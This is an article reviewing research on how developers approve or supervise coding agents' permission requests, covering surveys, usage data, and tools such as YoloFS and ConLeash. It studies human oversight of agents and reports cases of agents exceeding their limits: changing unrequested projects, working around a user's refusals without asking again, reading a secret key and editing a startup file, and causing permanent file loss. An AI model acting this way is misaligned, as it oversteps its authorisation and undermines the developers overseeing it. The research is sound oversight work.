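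Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.383), but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

The 61% includes both developers who read nothing and developers who read every request except web searches. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be sensible. Their result is better evidence that reviewing code and approving actions are separate habits than that most developers are reckless.

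Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful review: reading secrets, accessing personal or confidential data, changing production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Diff readers may also just be more careful people, but most other careful review habits showed no such pattern. The researchers tested 76 combinations of habit and action type and found only six significant associations. In one of these, developers who consulted documentation were less careful about requests to read secrets.

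Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it isn't fully explained by heavy users both hearing about more incidents and approving more requests. Approving requests freely could also lead to knowing about incidents, since people who do so are more likely to have experienced one.

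Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than other developers did. All of these findings are associations from a voluntary survey, so they can't show what would happen if a company trained its staff about agent incidents. But they give little reason to expect that awareness alone would fix the problem. This is consistent with the experiment by Park and colleagues, in which distrustful students still submitted insecure code.

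### How practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked how people handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Some looked mainly at one detail, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

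A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Others blamed deadlines or said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

The 48% who said they read carefully and the 13.6% who refused the dangerous command are from different groups, so the gap between the figures does not establish that people overrate themselves, though some surely do. Someone can also read a command carefully without recognising the danger.

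About 77% of practitioners said they check requests more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Checking reads less carefully than writes is a reasonable shortcut for protecting files from damage, but it's less reliable for protecting secrets, because an agent that can read a key may be able to leak it. Most respondents seemed aware of the difference, since 62% would never let an agent access sensitive data, but a request to read a folder may not show that there is a key inside.

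Even a careful answer to a permission prompt can fail to express what the developer wants. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between "don't run this command" and "don't try to do this at all".

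They also warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. Someone may approve 40 similar requests because they are tired, so those approvals don't show that they want the software to learn to approve the next one automatically.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's usage data suggest that quick approvals may also reflect a different way of supervising agents among experienced developers. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (the work an agent does between starting and stopping) among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

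Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* observes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubles but more than 90% of turns still run without interruption.

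An interruption is weak evidence that someone caught a mistake, let alone a dangerous one, because people interrupt agents for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some people stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

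Watching is also a poor substitute for approval when an action can't be undone, because the command may finish before the developer has read it.

The data can't show that experience causes the change. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted agents more from the start, and those who disliked the tool would have left. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether developers who watch agents and interrupt them review approval requests less closely, which would show whether one kind of supervision is replacing the other.

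The agent can also stop on its own. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and only 11% of its stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting. These questions mostly help settle what the developer wants, like the clarifying questions other assistants ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and the counts don't include the times it should have asked but didn't.

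### Showing what a command will do

If commands are hard to judge, a prompt could show their effects instead. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling Rust programs. If the project depends on a malicious package, the build can read the key the developer uses to log in to other computers and change a settings file outside the project. The prompt shows only `cargo build`, so even a developer who read it carefully would have no reason to refuse.

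Their study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files suggests that such effects matter. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. Among cases where it was known whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these percentages don't describe a typical accident.

YoloFS is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a provisional state. The agent can see what each command did and undo it, and changes become permanent only after the user reviews and accepts them. Reviewing changes can't reverse the theft of a password, so YoloFS also controls access to sensitive files while the agent works.

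On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and YoloFS held them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed fewer responses from the user.

These measurements cover only agents and a file system, so they don't show whether a developer would reject the three remaining changes. Rejecting them would be difficult because the harmful changes that reach the final review already look like legitimate work. A long list of harmless changes could also hide them, as a large diff does. Still, the developer would at least be judging something that has happened rather than predicting the result of a command.

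How a prompt arranges its information may matter as much as what it includes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a test of this in which researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, with 20 people per version and 12 decisions per person.

The simplest permission prompt showed a conventional request, and another added details of the action. The last two gave identical facts about the action, the rules and the agent's earlier actions, but one listed the history chronologically and the other linked it to the cumulative consequences. Any difference in results between those two must come from the arrangement. The volunteers judged both unsafe and legitimate requests, so the design can distinguish better judgement from general caution.

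Other suggestions remain proposals. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings for actions that can't. Wu and colleagues suggest previewing which files or resources an action will affect. They leave open whether previews would improve decisions or only make people more confident. That concern is reasonable, since people in the experiments liked the less effective design.

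### Approving a plan, or setting rules in advance

A developer could instead approve a whole plan once, with the agent asking again only if it departed from that plan. This would replace dozens of small decisions with one that people seem to engage with. It would also fit what developers say they want. Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked for, 59% wanted it to check in when it left the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

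An agent can follow an approved plan and still do harm. For example, a developer may approve "Move the customer records to the new database", and the agent may then write a command that deletes the old records before copying them. A plan would therefore need to specify what the agent may delete, send or overwrite.

The evidence on when to ask is mostly about what users prefer. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake might force them to start again. This supports asking before the work is finished, but it doesn't show how many mistakes people would catch.

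Standing rules did badly in the one comparison that measured protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. A second approved or denied only those that a model passed on, which included all seven that went beyond the task. The third wrote four rules beforehand for whether actions with certain kinds of consequences should run, be blocked or require approval.

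In their summary of results from 113 participants, Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. Developers writing rules for their own code might do better, since the study's tasks included errands such as booking a ride to the airport. But where their rules trigger a prompt, their protection would still depend on how well that prompt works.

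### Choosing how far a permission reaches

Allowing an action only once means more prompts later, while always allowing it can give the agent far more access than the developer intended. For example, a developer who always allows a file-search tool so that the agent can find a price list may also be letting it search their personal files.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a tool that offers choices in between, such as allowing searches only within `/project/sales/`. Once the user chooses a boundary, ConLeash permits similar requests inside it and asks again when the agent tries to cross it. It works with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to files, email and other services.

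The researchers compared ConLeash with ordinary prompts in a study of 16 people. Each person did three tasks with each interface. The agent's actions were recorded in advance to keep the requests the same. In four of the six tasks, the agent eventually went beyond what it was asked to do. In one, it fixed a login bug as requested, then read a secret key and changed a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

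| Result | ConLeash | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that granted lasting permission | 46.3%, within a boundary | 13.3%, for the whole tool |
| "I understood what I was authorizing" (median, 1–5) | 5 | 4 |
| Prompts not overly disruptive (median, 1–5) | 4 | 3 |
| Confident that later actions stayed within what they intended (median, 1–5) | 5 | 3 |
| Participants who preferred it | 15 | 0 |

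All three differences in ratings were statistically significant. The remaining participant had no preference. ConLeash automatically permitted 41.9% of the agent's actions because they fell within a boundary the participant had already approved.

Li and colleagues argue that the extra lasting permissions made people safer, because each had a boundary and crossing it produced a new prompt. This is true only if people refuse harmful requests when the new prompt appears. Someone who approves the reading of a secret key gains little from the extra prompt. The user study reports which permissions people chose and how they rated the prompts, but not how often they refused harmful requests. The participants' low use of unlimited permissions with ordinary prompts could also be a sign of good judgement.

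The sessions were short, and a researcher was present on a video call throughout, so participants probably paid more attention than they would at work. Before the study, only three of the 16 said they read permission prompts carefully and decided each time.

ConLeash might still help by making prompts rarer and more informative. In a separate test on 50 recorded sessions from six developers, it detected 278 of the 291 occasions when an agent crossed a boundary the user had approved. But those sessions contained only 1,435 actions, so the tool would have asked about nearly one action in five. A developer could therefore reach the fiftieth prompt after about 260 actions, and most of the earlier requests could have been harmless, since moving to a different folder can count as a crossing.
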